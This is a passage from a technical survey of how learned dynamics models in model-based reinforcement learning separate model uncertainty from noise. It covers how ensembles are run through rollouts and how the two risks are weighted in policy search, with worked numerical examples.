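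Ensembles with a variance split averaged 0.59, which is worse than no split. This is weaker evidence against variance splits in dynamics models than it seems, because the method converts each variance into an entropy around the same average class scores. The two entropies therefore share a large component that has no counterpart in regression.

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate of an ensemble trained from scratch hardly responded to added noise (a correlation of 0.015), as it should, but the ensemble's noise estimate tracked the amount of data almost perfectly (0.947 in absolute value) when it should not have. On CIFAR-10, the noise estimates rose as the training set grew, so a penalty on noise would have been weakest for the models with the least data.

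For the noise test, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the noise estimate, and treating a ratio above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. This threshold is too strict for regression. The average of $n$ readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so doubling the noise variance should also double the model uncertainty, giving a ratio of 1 even if the split is perfect. This probably helps explain why the true correlation in the regression tasks was 0.42 and not zero. Absolute changes are more informative. With 100 readings, raising the noise variance from 1 to 2 should raise model uncertainty only from 0.01 to 0.02.

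In a dynamics model's training data, the next state in one transition is also the starting state of the following one, so a designer should add the noise only where the state is the outcome to predict. Noise in the inputs would hide the true state and make the dynamics harder to learn.

### Leaving the training distribution

Estimated model uncertainty should also rise on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether estimated model uncertainty was higher for red wines than for white wines held out of training. The score was the probability that a random red wine gets a higher estimate than a random held-out white wine, so guessing would score 0.5. Most methods scored above 0.9, and their ranking agreed well with their ranking by accuracy on the ground-truth tasks.

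Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, however, so simple distance from the training data scored 0.98. The paper then matched red and white wines by distance, which left only unusual combinations of features to detect. The best score fell to 0.67, for the neural ensemble, and the two methods that had been most accurate on the ground-truth tasks scored 0.53 and 0.55. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart still scored 0.95, so the matched wines remained distinguishable. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that results depended on the test. Their best detector of corrupted images had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its advantage when the severity rose by one level.

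A turbine controller could easily encounter both kinds of shift. The pressure might go far outside the logged range, or an ordinary pressure and an ordinary speed might occur together for the first time. A penalty on epistemic risk that works in the first case may be close to zero in the second.

Models that plan from camera images compress each image into a *latent state*, a short list of learned numbers, and predict the next latent state from the current one. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Ensemble disagreement was informative about single steps. But in 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, it soon fell to the level for familiar states while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts drifting back towards well-known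 latent states, whether or not the real system would. The epistemic penalty therefore fades along the rollout, and in these experiments the models also overestimated the reward. A designer should test disagreement on states from rollouts as well as on recorded ones.

### When misfit looks like noise

A model can pass all of these tests and still have a badly wrong split. Suppose the outcome is exactly $y=x^2$, with no noise, and the training data are 1,000 points spread evenly between −1 and 1. A designer fits straight lines with a constant noise variance. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and the average squared error around it is

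$$\mathbb E\bigl[(x^2-\tfrac13)^2\bigr]=\tfrac15-\tfrac19=\tfrac4{45}\approx0.089.$$

Maximum likelihood training fits this error as noise. An ensemble of such lines trained on resamples of the data gives roughly the following estimates.

| Input | True outcome | Prediction | Squared error | Epistemic variance | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.0005 | 0.089 |
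| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 13.4 | 0.0018 | 0.089 |

Using ten times as much data would cut the epistemic variance to a tenth and leave the noise estimate at 0.089, as expected if the split were correct. Adding noise with variance 0.01 would raise the noise estimate by 0.01 and leave the epistemic variance tiny. The two estimates are uncorrelated, and the epistemic variance is about 20 times higher at $x=2$ than at $x=0$. Yet the true noise is zero, and at $x=2$ the epistemic variance is several thousand times smaller than the squared error.

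Neural networks can fit a parabola, but they misfit harder functions in the same way. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions, kept the networks from following the oscillations, so on the left the ensemble's noise estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low. They found the same problem on a real regression dataset. Likelihood training can add to this problem because it can settle on very poor but stable fits, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

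The ground-truth tasks support the same conclusion. Wizgall and colleagues compared each epistemic estimate with the posterior variance and with a broader target that adds the squared gap between the prediction and the posterior mean. The estimates from all 17 methods followed the variance more closely, so they largely missed the error of the prediction itself. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) assumes noise-free data and attributes the output of its variance head, which is usually interpreted as noise, mainly to a misspecified model.

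Repeated measurements can reveal the misfit. If a designer measures the outcome twice from the same state, true noise differs between the two measurements, while the model's error stays the same. The product of the two residuals therefore averages to the squared error of the prediction, without the noise. At $x=1$ in the example, both residuals are 2/3 and their product is 0.44, which matches the squared error in the table. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into training by having a network learn to predict pairs of independent outcomes for the same input. If the network is calibrated, any correlation it predicts within a pair comes from inputs that it wrongly treats as alike. The paper also proves that the method needs real repeats, because a network trained on two copies of a single outcome gives only the total uncertainty.

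A simulator can be reset to the same state, but a running plant rarely returns to one, and recorded states leave out some variables. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) list missing state variables and a wrong functional form among the ways a model's structure can be wrong. They argue that neither a single model nor more data can settle whether the structure is right. This seems too pessimistic about functional form, which repeated measurements from the same state can test, but it is closer to the truth for missing variables. If the wind goes unrecorded, for example, its effect looks like misfit when measurements are taken a second apart, because they share the same wind, and like noise when they are taken a week apart, because the wind differs.

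For a separately weighted penalty, the consequence depends on $w_A$. If $w_A$ is zero, because the designer cares only about long-run averages, misfit adds almost nothing to the policy's penalty, and the optimiser can exploit it. If $w_A$ is positive, the noise penalty also applies to misfit. This gives some accidental protection, but it also drives the policy away from low-noise states that the model fits badly. In the example it has neither effect, because the penalty is the same at $x=2$ as at $x=0$.

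### What disagreement leaves out

The lines in the ensemble disagreed at all only because they were trained on different resamples. If they had differed only in their random starting weights, they would all have converged to the same line and the epistemic variance would have been zero. Jiménez and colleagues make this their second criticism, arguing that comparing training runs on one dataset doesn't show how predictions would vary if the data had come out differently.

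To measure the missing part, they generated 20 datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. The spread across all 200 networks was larger than within an ordinary ten-member ensemble. Every method they tried, including ensembles trained on resampled data, gave estimates that were too low. With real data, a designer can approximate the experiment by dividing the logs into separate parts and training several networks on each, although training on less data will exaggerate the spread. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Raising $w_E$ compensates for an underestimate only if it is uniform across states.

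The size of the ensemble's disagreement can also depend on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the initial weights. Young shows this for linear models with more weights than data points, trained from random initial weights of scale $\alpha$. The ensemble's variance at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert P_Nx\rVert^2$, where $P_Nx$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the training data never vary in. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the epistemic variance with no change in the data, which has the same effect as quadrupling the weight $w_E$ on that variance. If the true weights come from a normal prior of scale $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx\rVert^2$, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly and its variance is wrong only by a constant factor. A designer can absorb that factor into $w_E$, but has to tune $w_E$ again after changing how the networks are initialized.

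### Whether model uncertainty is the reducible part

The test of adding data assumes that model uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Young proves that this assumption can't serve as a definition of model uncertainty alongside mutual information, the standard measure. In the two-place construction described earlier, a hidden switch determines the outcome at a place where nobody has collected data. Under mutual information, all of the uncertainty there ($\log 2\approx0.69$ nats) is epistemic and none is noise, yet no amount of further data from the usual place reduces it. Young calls this result a non-partition theorem because "noise" and "reducible by more data" don't cover all the cases. A separate theorem shows that the textbook definition would have to class this uncertainty as noise, so no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure.

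The proposed remedy is to specify which data would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the outcome at the second place matches the switch only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.368 nats, and it stays there no matter how much data comes from the usual place. Ten observations at the second place bring it below about 0.006 nats. If one example in a thousand comes from the second place, at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains after 780 examples. Familiar data can even increase the epistemic part. In a related example with smooth functions, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32.

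A flat curve in the data test therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty is noise. For this reason, Young's version of the test is one-sided. It tests only for a significant fall, which would show that the usual data carry information about the unknown.

Disagreement doesn't identify these cases either. Young trained eight small networks on the 90% version. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, against a true value of 0.368. Every network had learned to forecast an even chance of either outcome, which was sensible, but a penalty on epistemic risk would have fallen almost to zero. This result applies to networks trained on many problems with the switch in different positions. An ordinary dynamics ensemble is trained on only one dataset and is closer to the linear case above, where disagreement persists but its size depends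 on the initial weights.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, take a different view of the competing measures. Bülte and colleagues judge such measures by axioms, but on this account a measure simply follows from the choice of loss function. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information, and squared error leads to the variance split. For an ensemble of $M$ members and a true mean $\mu$, the squared-error version is

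$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\mu-\hat y)^2\bigr]=(\bar\mu-\mu)^2+\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2+\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is an outcome drawn from a randomly chosen member. The last two terms are the familiar epistemic and noise parts. The first is the bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. Take the earlier ensemble with means 0, 0, 2, 2, for which both parts equal 1. If the true mean is 4, the bias term is 9, and neither $w_E$ nor $w_A$ acts on it.

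This account explains why measures disagree, and it is another reason to prefer the variance split when planning for average cost. It doesn't justify the textbook definition, because we can't tell from the formula which term more data would reduce. Alamri and colleagues also show that whether disagreement counts as epistemic depends on how the designer uses the ensemble. It does if the designer will rely on a single member, because disagreement then reflects uncertainty about which one to trust. If the designer merges the members into one predictive distribution, disagreement becomes part of that distribution's spread, which conventionally counts as noise. Merging them before applying the penalty would therefore move all the disagreement into the term that $w_A$ multiplies and leave the term that $w_E$ multiplies at zero.

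## Carrying the two uncertainties through simulated rollouts

The splits and tests described so far apply to a single predicted step, but a policy's cost builds up over a whole rollout. Noise partly cancels across the steps, whereas the model can be wrong in the same way at every step. Model uncertainty that looks negligible compared with the noise at each step can therefore account for much of the uncertainty about the total cost. Whether a designer sees this depends on how the program runs the candidate models.

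### A hundred steps with the same error

For example, a policy might run for 100 steps, where the cost of each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model's prediction of that cost is also off by the same amount at every step. The designer doesn't know this amount, but the ensemble's disagreement gives the correct standard deviation for it, 0.1.

The noise contributes a variance of $100\times1^2=100$ to the total cost. The error sums to 100 times its per-step size, so it also contributes a variance of $(100\times0.1)^2=100$. The total cost has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$, and half of its variance is epistemic. At any single step, the epistemic share of the variance is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%.

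If a program instead draws a new error at every step, the errors cancel as the noise does and contribute a variance of only $100\times0.1^2=1$. The epistemic variance is then 100 times too small, and the standard deviation of the total cost is about 10.

| Steps | Standard deviation, same error throughout | Epistemic share | Standard deviation, error redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 |
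| 10 | 3.3 | 9% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 91% | 31.8 |

When errors are redrawn at each step, the epistemic share stays at 1% for every rollout length. The epistemic variance is too small by a factor equal to the number of steps, so a larger $w_E$ could compensate at only one length.

An error that is identical at every step is an extreme case. If the error instead takes a new, unrelated value every ten steps, it contributes $10\times(10\times0.1)^2=10$ to the variance, which is 9% of the total. The error's share therefore depends on how far a mistake in one state carries over to the next states the policy visits.

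### Three ways to run an ensemble

A rollout through a *probabilistic ensemble* needs a rule for choosing which member predicts the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes two schemes, one that picks a random member for each rollout and keeps it to the end, and another that picks a new member at every step. Both draw fresh noise at every step from the current member's predicted distribution.

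Only the first scheme lets a designer split the variance of the outcome. The designer groups the rollouts by member and compares the variance between and within groups, as in the nested sampling described earlier. If the member changes at every step, the rollouts can't be grouped this way. *SJEPA* (2026), which describes a world model that combines symbolic equations with neural networks, gives the reason for keeping one model. Model uncertainty concerns a single set of true dynamics, and redrawing the model at each step adds variation over time that the real dynamics don't have.

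Five members and 20 rollouts were sufficient in the 2018 paper's experiments, which is four rollouts per member if they are shared evenly. That may be enough to estimate an average cost, but it is too few to separate epistemic variance from noise. The variance of the group averages again includes part of the noise variance, here a quarter, which would add 25 to an epistemic variance of 100 in the 100-step example. More rollouts reduce this bias, but with only five members the variance estimate would still have a standard error of about 70%, assuming normal draws.

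The third scheme averages the members' predictions at each step and feeds the average back to all of them. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this scheme and records the variance across members at each step as a measure of model uncertainty. The paper gives conditions under which this variance stays above zero away from the training data, so it can still be used to flag unfamiliar states. But because every member starts each step from the same state, the recorded variance covers only one step of error, not the error accumulated over the rollout. If the numbers in the 100-step example described a robot's position, the recorded standard deviation would still be 0.1 at the last step, while the standard deviation of the actual position error would be 10.

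Averaging also removes the noise, because the simulated next state in this method is the mean prediction with nothing added. A weight $w_A$ on the spread of simulated outcomes would therefore have no dynamics noise to act on. The average may also not be a possible state. If half the members predict that the canoeist goes over the falls and restarts at 0, and half predict that he stops at 4.5, the rollout continues from 2.25, a position no member predicts.

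### Whether redrawing is too wide or too narrow

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, studied an example close to the one above. A state follows $x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k$, where $w_k$ is noise and $\theta$ is an unknown constant. They simulated 20,000 trajectories with $\theta$ fixed within each one, and found a much larger spread than when $\theta$ was redrawn at each step. If $\theta$ has standard deviation $s$, its long-run contribution to the state has standard deviation $20s$ when it is fixed, but only about $3.2s$ when it is redrawn. The two versions give the same one-step predictions, so one-step tests of the model can't distinguish them.

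Methods for Gaussian processes had often made this mistake, treating successive predictions as independent even though a Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions, whose values at nearby inputs are closely related. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found the same error in earlier work on propagating uncertainty and extended the analysis to continuous-time dynamics. Correcting it takes extra computation. Exact sampling by the method of Hewing and colleagues takes time that grows with the cube of the rollout length, though they also give faster approximations. An ensemble avoids the problem because each member is already a complete function, so the program only has to use the same member throughout the rollout.

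Hewing and colleagues also show that redrawing does little harm if the unknown function varies so quickly that its values at successive states are almost unrelated, because independent draws are then nearly correct. But in smooth physical systems, those values are usually closely related.

Yet Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise redrawing the ensemble member at each step for making the spread too large. They report that most recent model-based methods do this. In a one-dimensional random walk, they trained a very small ensemble on 1,000 real rollouts of 100 steps, and its simulated rollouts soon spread out far more than the real ones.

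The two criticisms are compatible because they compare redrawing with different targets. Hewing and colleagues want a distribution that covers everything the designer doesn't know, which in the 100-step example has a standard deviation of 14.1. Frauenknecht and colleagues want simulated data that resemble the real environment, which has noise but no model error, so their target is 10. Redrawing gives 10.05, much too narrow for Hewing and colleagues' purpose and slightly too wide for Frauenknecht and colleagues'. If the model error were as large as the noise, with a standard deviation of 1 per step, redrawing would give 14.1, which is wrong for both purposes because the designer's full uncertainty would be about 100 and the real environment would still have 10.

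When a rollout keeps one ensemble member throughout, that member's errors in a region persist and can carry the simulated state far from anything realistic. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, keep one member and end the rollout when disagreement passes a threshold. They use these rollouts, which typically last 64 to 512 steps, to train a policy with memory that can infer from its experience which candidate model fits the real system. If the rollout switched models at every step, the policy would have no stable dynamics to identify.

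Long rollouts also reduced overestimation. A policy's training target is the sum of the simulated rewards from the rollout and an estimate of the rewards after it ends, which tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the target after a 5-step rollout but less than 1 after 512 steps. The method doesn't penalise model uncertainty, which amounts to setting $w_E=0$. Across 33 datasets it was competitive with leading methods that are deliberately pessimistic, and it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. Versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated badly.

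### Removing model error from the rollout

Frauenknecht and colleagues propose *Infoprop*, a way of running an ensemble so that the simulated states follow the noise without the model error. They treat each member's prediction as a noisy reading of the true distribution and combine the readings, as engineers combine measurements from several sensors. For a single state variable, with members that predict means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the combined estimates are

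$$\sigma_*^2=\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_i\frac1{\sigma_i^2}\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad \mu_*=\sigma_*^2\,\frac1M\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \delta^2=\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\mu_*)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_*^2$ estimates the noise, $\mu_*$ is an average that gives more weight to members with low predicted noise, and $\delta^2$ estimates the variance due to model error. The program then draws an outcome $\hat y$ from a randomly chosen member. This outcome contains both noise and model error, so the program works out how much of its distance from $\mu_*$ is probably noise. The fraction is

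$$K=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2+\delta^2}.$$

The next state comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_*+K(\hat y-\mu_*)$ and variance $(1-K)\sigma_*^2$. (This is a *Kalman update*, the standard formula for estimating a signal from a noisy reading.)

The earlier ensemble with means 0, 0, 2, 2 and variances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 gives $\sigma_*^2=0.75$, $\mu_*=0.5$ and $\delta^2=1.25$, so $K=0.375$. If the random draw is 2.5, it lies 2 above $\mu_*$. The update treats $2K=0.75$ of this distance as noise and adds it to $\mu_*$, so the next state has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of about 0.47.

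Averaged over all possible draws, the variance of the next state is $K\sigma_*^2+(1-K)\sigma_*^2=\sigma_*^2$, which is the estimated noise. The leftover variance, $(1-K)\sigma_*^2$, measures the remaining uncertainty about what the real system would have done. It is zero when all the members predict the same mean, and it grows as their means diverge. Under the method's normal approximations, the leftover variance doesn't depend on $\hat y$, so a program could get statistically identical rollouts by drawing directly from the combined distribution and computing the leftover variance separately.

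Infoprop stops a rollout based on the entropy of the leftover, using two rules. The first ends the rollout when the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the values on real data, which catches unfamiliar states. The second ends it when the sum of the entropies along the rollout reaches 100 times the first percentile of those values. A rollout can therefore last about 100 steps if all its predictions are among the most precise, and ends sooner otherwise. Frauenknecht and colleagues apply both rules to each state variable separately.

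The method assumes that the ensemble members don't underestimate the noise and that their predictions are right on average. These assumptions need to hold only where the first rule allows the program to use the model. The first assumption makes the method sensitive to the collapsed variance heads described earlier. If four members predict a noise variance of 1 and a fifth predicts 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.048, because the fifth member dominates the average. The second assumption rules out errors that all members share, which the ensemble can't detect.

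On the random walk, Infoprop rollouts closely followed the real ones and were slightly more random, as expected if the ensemble overestimates the noise a little. Frauenknecht and colleagues then used Infoprop to train policies for simulated robots, with five seeds per experiment. For a one-legged hopper, the simulated data stayed realistic over rollouts of up to 100 steps, whereas two earlier methods that redraw the ensemble member produced more distorted data in only 10 or 11 steps. The Infoprop policies matched or beat both methods on the main tasks. Their 2026 overview also describes a small unicycle robot that used Infoprop to learn to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) build a safety filter on Infoprop rollouts.

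More realistic simulated data didn't always produce better policies. On a simulated humanoid, training became unstable towards the end, although the simulated data still matched the real data. On the hopper, the strictest stopping rule tested gave the best data but unstable returns, while a looser rule gave steadier learning. The researchers suspect that the network that estimates long-term rewards overfits to the data. Layer normalisation, a common stabilising technique, made learning stable even under the strictest rule.

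Infoprop's main limitation for a criterion with separate weights is that it removes model error from the simulated spread, even though the model's predictions still contain that error. In the 100-step example, its rollouts would have a standard deviation of about 10, all of it from noise. The simulated average could still differ from the true one by an amount with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulated costs would not reflect this. Infoprop rollouts are suitable for estimating the risk that $w_A$ multiplies, but the designer needs another measure for $w_E$, such as the summed entropies or the spread between members that each run their own rollouts.

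### A recursion for the epistemic variance

A program can also compute the epistemic variance of long-term reward for each state without running separate rollouts for every candidate model. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onward, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Reinforcement learning usually computes values with the *Bellman equation*, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. A value already averages over noise, so its variance across candidate models, $U(s)$, is entirely epistemic.

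*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives an equation of this kind for $U$, and Luis Goncalves (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, develops it further. The law of total variance shows where it comes from. Suppose that both the model and the next state $s'$ are random, and consider the variance of $V(s')$. Grouping by model, it equals the variance across models of the expected next value, plus the average variance within a model. Grouping by next state, it equals the variance of the average value $\bar v(s')$ across next states, plus the average of $U(s')$. Setting the two equal gives, for known rewards,

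$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Bigl(\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{s'}\bigl[\bar v(s')\bigr]-\mathbb E_P\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{s'}(V(s')\mid P)\bigr]}_{\text{local term}}+\mathbb E_{s'}\bigl[U(s')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $P$ is a candidate model. In the terms without a given $P$, the next state follows the average of the candidate models.

The local term can be negative, even though it is part of a measure of uncertainty. In one example, a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and every candidate model agrees on this. B is worth 5. Half the models put the value of A at 0 and half at 10, so $U(A)=25$ and $U(B)=0$. Ignoring the discount, the starting state is worth either 2.5 or 7.5, which is a variance of 6.25. The average of $U(A)$ and $U(B)$ is 12.5, twice as much. Uncertainty about A matters less at the start because the starting state leads to A only half the time, and the local term of −6.25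 corrects the average to account for this.

Earlier equations left out the correction, so they gave only an upper bound. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) traces the excess to noise in the next state, and Luis Goncalves adds that the two versions agree when the dynamics and the policy are both deterministic. In his small example, the correct variance is 15.7 and the older bound is 21.3, which is 36% higher. A penalty based on the older bound would partly penalize noise as if it were model uncertainty.

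The equation is exact only if the models' errors in different states are independent and no trajectory visits a state more than once. These strong assumptions exclude the persistent error in the 100-step example. If the recursion were applied to that example, with a separate uncertain cost for each step, it would give an epistemic variance of 1, as if the error were redrawn at each step, instead of 100.

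For larger problems, Luis Goncalves uses a neural network version that partly avoids this. Each ensemble member generates its own rollouts, and a separate value network learns from each set. The variance across these networks captures a persistent error, and in the 100-step example it would give the correct 100. But the method passes this variance through the recursion as if it were the local term, so the same error is counted again at every later state. Without discounting, the result in the example would be about 3,400. Luis Goncalves presents the result as an upper bound, adopted because estimates of the older equations' local term, which has no negative correction, were typically around 0.001, too small to train a network on. On four hopper datasets with five seeds each, the bound performed more consistently than the simple variance across networks. An overestimate can still be useful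 if it ranks policies correctly, but the weight on it then has no fixed meaning in units of cost.

### A test on a robot world model

Few studies check whether uncertainty in long rollouts matches the actual errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) does so for RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U has an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward when it trains a policy. Singh tested the released model on ten recorded 20-second episodes, which provide 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps.

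Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. Errors grow with time, so almost any quantity that also grows will correlate with them, but disagreement correlated more strongly than a count of the steps so far.

The disagreement was far too small. If errors are normal and an uncertainty estimate is calibrated, 68% of the errors lie within one predicted standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The evaluation code feeds the ensemble mean back to every member, so the disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step of error. When Singh ran each member on its own predictions, that share rose to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between disagreement and error on a logarithmic scale.

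The rest of the gap has other causes. Even for one step, where no error has accumulated, coverage was 16% and the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Singh also trained ensembles on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With separate rollouts, five members that shared a network reached 46% coverage at 100 steps, and five independently trained members reached 60%. That comparison used only four trajectories, and it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing because the independent ensemble also has 3.5 times as many parameters.

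A designer could absorb a constant error in scale into $w_E$, but in the released model the error changed with the length of the rollout. To restore 68% coverage, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. A separate multiplier for each length, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, brought one-sigma coverage close to 68%. Large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, against a nominal 95%. On episodes that Singh's own models had not seen, rescaling gave mixed results.

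RWM-U's noise estimate failed completely. Each member also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the noise, and in the released model this was about 1,800 times smaller than the one-step error. The cause is the training loss. The code draws a sample $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ from the predicted distribution, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and computes its squared distance from the recorded outcome $y$. On average this loss is

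$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\mu+\sigma\epsilon-y)^2\bigr]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The loss is lowest at $\sigma=0$, whatever the mean and the outcome. It lacks the penalty for too small a variance that the likelihood loss described earlier gets from dividing the squared error by the variance. Singh confirmed this explanation on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small. With a likelihood loss, which the code contains but doesn't use, it was within about 2% of the true value on average.

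The developers of RWM-U had interpreted the low estimates as evidence that the robot's environment is nearly free of noise. The collapse doesn't affect their penalty, which uses only disagreement, but a designer who added a noise penalty with weight $w_A$ would penalise almost nothing. The fault may be uncommon. Of the 13 public code repositories Singh inspected, ten use the same kind of variance head, but only one of those ten has an option to train it on this loss.

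Singh studied one robot with one gait and one dataset and trained no policy, so the study doesn't show how much the wrong scale affects behaviour. The released files don't record which data the model was trained on, so some test episodes may have been in the training data. RWM-U trains policies with a different scheme, in which one member drives each simulated robot. Singh didn't test that scheme, so the 4.6% figure applies to the evaluation code but may not apply to the rollouts a policy learns from.

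### When rollouts return to familiar states

Running members separately helps when errors make their predictions diverge. In the latent-state models of *Biased Dreams*, rollouts instead appear to drift back to familiar states. Berger and colleagues trained *recurrent state space models*, the type used in Dreamer agents, to control simulated bodies from camera images in four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "cheetah", hopping on one leg and running with a walker. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps, and they tested two versions of the model, one with continuous and one with discrete latent variables.

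To measure the error, they trained an extra network to read body positions from the latent state. They took the actions from a 50-step simulated rollout, ran them in the real simulator from the same starting position, and compared the positions at every step. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state, and they used the disagreement among these predictions to estimate model uncertainty. For each task and run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar, and made ten rollouts from each.

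This selection may explain part of the fall in disagreement when rollouts start from unfamiliar states, since states picked for extreme disagreement usually lead to less extreme ones. But it can't explain the result for familiar states, where disagreement stayed low and flat while the position error grew.

When the model received a new camera image at each step, its errors stayed small if it started from familiar states and shrank if it started from unfamiliar ones. The problem therefore arises when the model runs on its own predictions. For comparison, the authors ran an ordinary ensemble on the body positions and speeds of a similar cheetah. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, with large errors and high disagreement. A penalty or a stopping rule would have caught these rollouts, whereas one that returns to familiar states looks normal throughout.

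Berger and colleagues measured the overestimated rewards over 1,000 random starting states per run. The overestimate is plausible if the familiar states come from a trained, well-performing agent. A simulated stumble then tends to turn back into normal running, so training does little to discourage stumbling.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states in the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation, not a definitive finding. The way the ensemble was used may also contribute. One world model generated every rollout and the ensemble only assessed each step, so disagreement could not accumulate, much as in the RWM-U evaluation. A further test would be to have each ensemble member generate its own rollout and measure the spread at the end. If every member drifts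 back to the same familiar states, this spread will be small too. Berger and colleagues suspect this would happen, and argue that a different latent model is needed because better uncertainty estimates alone won't be enough.

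## Penalising model uncertainty and noise with separate weights

When each candidate model generates its own rollouts, a designer can split the variance of the predicted cost at every step and decide how much each part should count. Depeweg and colleagues' 2018 criterion does this for the Bayesian neural network with latent inputs. Each set of weights $W$ drawn from the fitted posterior $q(W)$ is one candidate model, and the policy search minimises

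$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E[C]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{w_E^2\,\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_W\bigl(\mathbb E[c_t\mid W]\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic risk}}+w_A^2\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(c_t\mid W)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric risk}}}.$$

Epistemic risk is the variance of the candidates' average costs at step $t$. Aleatoric risk is the variance of the cost within a candidate, averaged over candidates. Both measure variance in the cost rather than the state, so uncertainty about a variable that never affects the cost adds nothing to either. Since each candidate keeps its weights for the whole rollout, the epistemic risk at step 50 includes the errors the candidates have accumulated by then.

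If both weights are zero, only the expected cost remains. If the weights are equal, the penalty is the ordinary standard deviation of each step's cost, multiplied by the common weight. If $w_A=0$, the policy search penalises only disagreement among the candidates, not noise.

In the ordinary criterion, a negative weight makes the agent seek risk. This formula squares the weights, so a negative weight has the same effect as a positive one, and an agent that should seek out model uncertainty needs a different formula.

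The two penalties also interact because they share a square root. Suppose at some step the standard deviation is 0.1 for the epistemic part and 1 for the noise. With $w_E=1$ and $w_A=0$, the penalty for model uncertainty is 0.1. With both weights at 1, the total penalty is 1.005, only 0.005 more than for the noise alone. Raising $w_A$ therefore makes the policy less sensitive to model uncertainty wherever the noise is large.

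### Estimating the two risks

The program picks a starting state at random from the recorded data, draws $M$ sets of weights and runs $N$ rollouts with each set. Rollouts that share a set of weights differ only in their latent inputs and output noise. All the rollouts start from the same state so that differences between starting states don't count as risk.

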